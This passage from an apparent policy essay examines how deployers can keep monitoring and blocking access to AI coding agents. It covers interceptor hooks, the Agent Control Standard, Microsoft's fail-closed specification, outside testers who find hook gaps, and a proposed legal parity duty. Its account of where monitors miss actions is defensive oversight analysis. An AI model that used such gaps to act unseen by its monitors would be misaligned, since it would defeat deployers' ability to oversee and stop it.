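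WorkOS, a software company, reported in August that the interceptor proposal was still a draft, although some companies were already running systems based on it. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* excludes how hooks work inside products such as Claude Code. Claude Code runs `git push --force` with its own Bash tool, not through MCP, so a validator would catch the command only if Anthropic or the deployer connected Claude Code to it.

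Two newer specifications, which share the same initials, define blocking hooks. The Agent Control Standard, released on 27 May 2026, calls for a hook whenever an agent receives input, uses a tool or starts a subagent. A separate program then allows, denies or modifies the action. Its backers donated it to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open-source community that publishes security guidance. The launch announcement named no coding-agent vendor that had adopted the standard, and the standard's section for coding agents was still in progress.

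Fogel (2026), whose company, Pillar Security, helped create the standard, explains in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that a product can implement a small mandatory core and leave out the optional layers. This makes adoption easier, but "compliant" could then mean much less than a deployer expects.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points at which a policy can check an agent, including just before a tool call. If a check fails to run properly, the specification calls for the agent to fail closed. Microsoft tests whether its .NET and Rust kits reach the same verdict in the same situation, so that a rule means the same thing in both. The tests don't check whether an agent's vendor has reported everything. The specification connects to whatever points the agent already exposes, so Microsoft's software couldn't restore one that a vendor removed.

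MCP shows that a standards body can require testing. A technical change to the protocol can't become final without a matching conformance test (Nwodo, 2026, *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*). But vendors choose whether to follow a standard. The hardest part will be getting Anthropic and OpenAI to accept a test that includes readable content, because either might have commercial reasons to withhold it. They could also easily use rival standards as an excuse to wait. Forkast reported in September that OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation were working on rules for agents without formal coordination.

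### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Outsiders have often found gaps in an interface without the vendor's help. Security researchers discovered the list of Apple programs that Mac firewalls couldn't filter, and Apple removed the list within months. A researcher could check for similar gaps in coding agents by running a set of known commands after each update and comparing what the computer did with what the hooks reported.

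A vendor might close a researcher's account or sue for breach of its terms, as Facebook and X did to people who studied them. A law could forbid this when researchers act in good faith, collect no more data than they need and report security holes privately before publishing.

For social media research, the European Commission found that X's contract can't forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data, and Boutopoulou has suggested that the UK could protect public-interest scraping. For AI, academics led by Shayne Longpre proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Such a promise would be quicker to arrange than a law, but a company could withdraw it.

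Vendors reasonably fear that thieves and rivals would pose as researchers. A rival could send a model thousands of requests in the name of safety and train its own model on the replies. The protection could exclude anyone who uses the results for training, though a vendor might not find out until much later. Vendors would also have to spend time on false claims, and courts would have to decide who acted in good faith.

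For a deployer, the larger problem is that permission to study an agent doesn't provide access to the evidence. A researcher who may lawfully study Codex still can't decrypt its messages, and can learn only a little from outside about a session on a vendor's servers. But testers don't need the vendor to build anything, so they can start on a new product the day it comes out. Their work would be most useful for revealing losses of monitoring access that deployers would otherwise miss, and publicity might then persuade the vendor to restore access.

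### A legal duty with a parity rule

Only a law can oblige a vendor to keep building the interface when it no longer wants to. A parity rule would require the vendor to give a deployer's monitor the same information its own monitor gets, at the same time, and the same power to block. EU banks and carmakers already have similar duties, but coding agent vendors don't.

Parity alone would leave large gaps. Auto-review checks only requests to leave Codex's sandbox, so OpenAI could comply by reporting those and nothing else. The law would therefore also need a minimum list of what every monitor receives:

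- the developer's request
- each tool call before it runs
- each approval or refusal, and who gave it
- the instructions that agents give each other

The law should cover any product in which a model acts on a deployer's files or systems, whether the product runs on a laptop or in the vendor's cloud. The EU's 2026 rule for cars similarly covers repair data wherever the carmaker sends it. A law that named hooks or command-line programs could soon be out of date.

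Deployers would also need a quick remedy when hooks stop working. EU banking rules let an app connect through a bank's customer website when the dedicated interface fails. A similar rule for coding agents could require vendors to keep their servers compatible with the last version of the harness whose hooks worked. The deployer could go back to that version the same day, without waiting for a regulator to investigate. The rule would need an exception for versions with dangerous security flaws.

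Vendors would have to document and maintain the interface, and some improvements would take longer to release. Small companies and volunteers who maintain open-source harnesses might struggle with the cost, so the duty could apply only above a certain number of users, as the Digital Services Act's main duties do. A regulator would need staff who could test the agents. Without them, the law might go unenforced for years, as the American ban on blocking health information did.

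Mandatory access can also attract attackers, as the Salt Typhoon attacks on wiretap systems showed. The risk is smaller here because each monitor would reach only its own deployer's sessions. Lawmakers could reduce it further by requiring vendors to let monitors observe and refuse actions, but not approve or rewrite them. Someone who took over a monitor could then spy on the agents or stop their work, but couldn't use the monitor to make them do something harmful.

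Vendors would still worry about copying, because a law might entitle a rival to the same instructions as any other customer. Lawmakers could let vendors set strict conditions on access, as the Digital Services Act does for trade secrets.

The most serious objection to legislation is that it is slow, as the long wait for an enforceable American rule on bank data shows. Vendors will probably have changed how their agents work by the time a law takes effect, which is another reason to define its scope broadly.

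### The proposals against the three tests

"Evidence missing" marks an answer that rests mainly on reasoning, because nobody has tried the proposal with coding agents or the results aren't public.

| Proposal | Survives a change in the vendor's interests? | Keeps its useful content? | Covers new products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned interfaces with notice | No, but the loss comes later | Only if the promise covers what the fields contain | No |
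| Contract terms set by large buyers | Until the contract ends | If the contract lists the content; evidence missing | If the contract includes them; evidence missing |
| Readable audit copy | Saved copies survive, but the vendor can stop making new ones | Yes for agents' instructions, if the copy matches what the vendor encrypted; evidence missing | No |
| Open standards with conformance tests | No, because vendors can stop following them | Only if the tests check content; evidence missing | Only if vendors adopt the standard for them; evidence missing |
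| Legal protection for uninvited testers | The right to investigate survives, but the interface may not | No, but testers can expose some losses | Yes for testing, though less so in the cloud; evidence missing |
| Legal duty with a parity rule | Yes in UK banking so far; evidence missing for coding agents | If the law adds a minimum list; evidence missing | If the law covers any product that does the same work; evidence missing, since the EU's rule for cars is too new |
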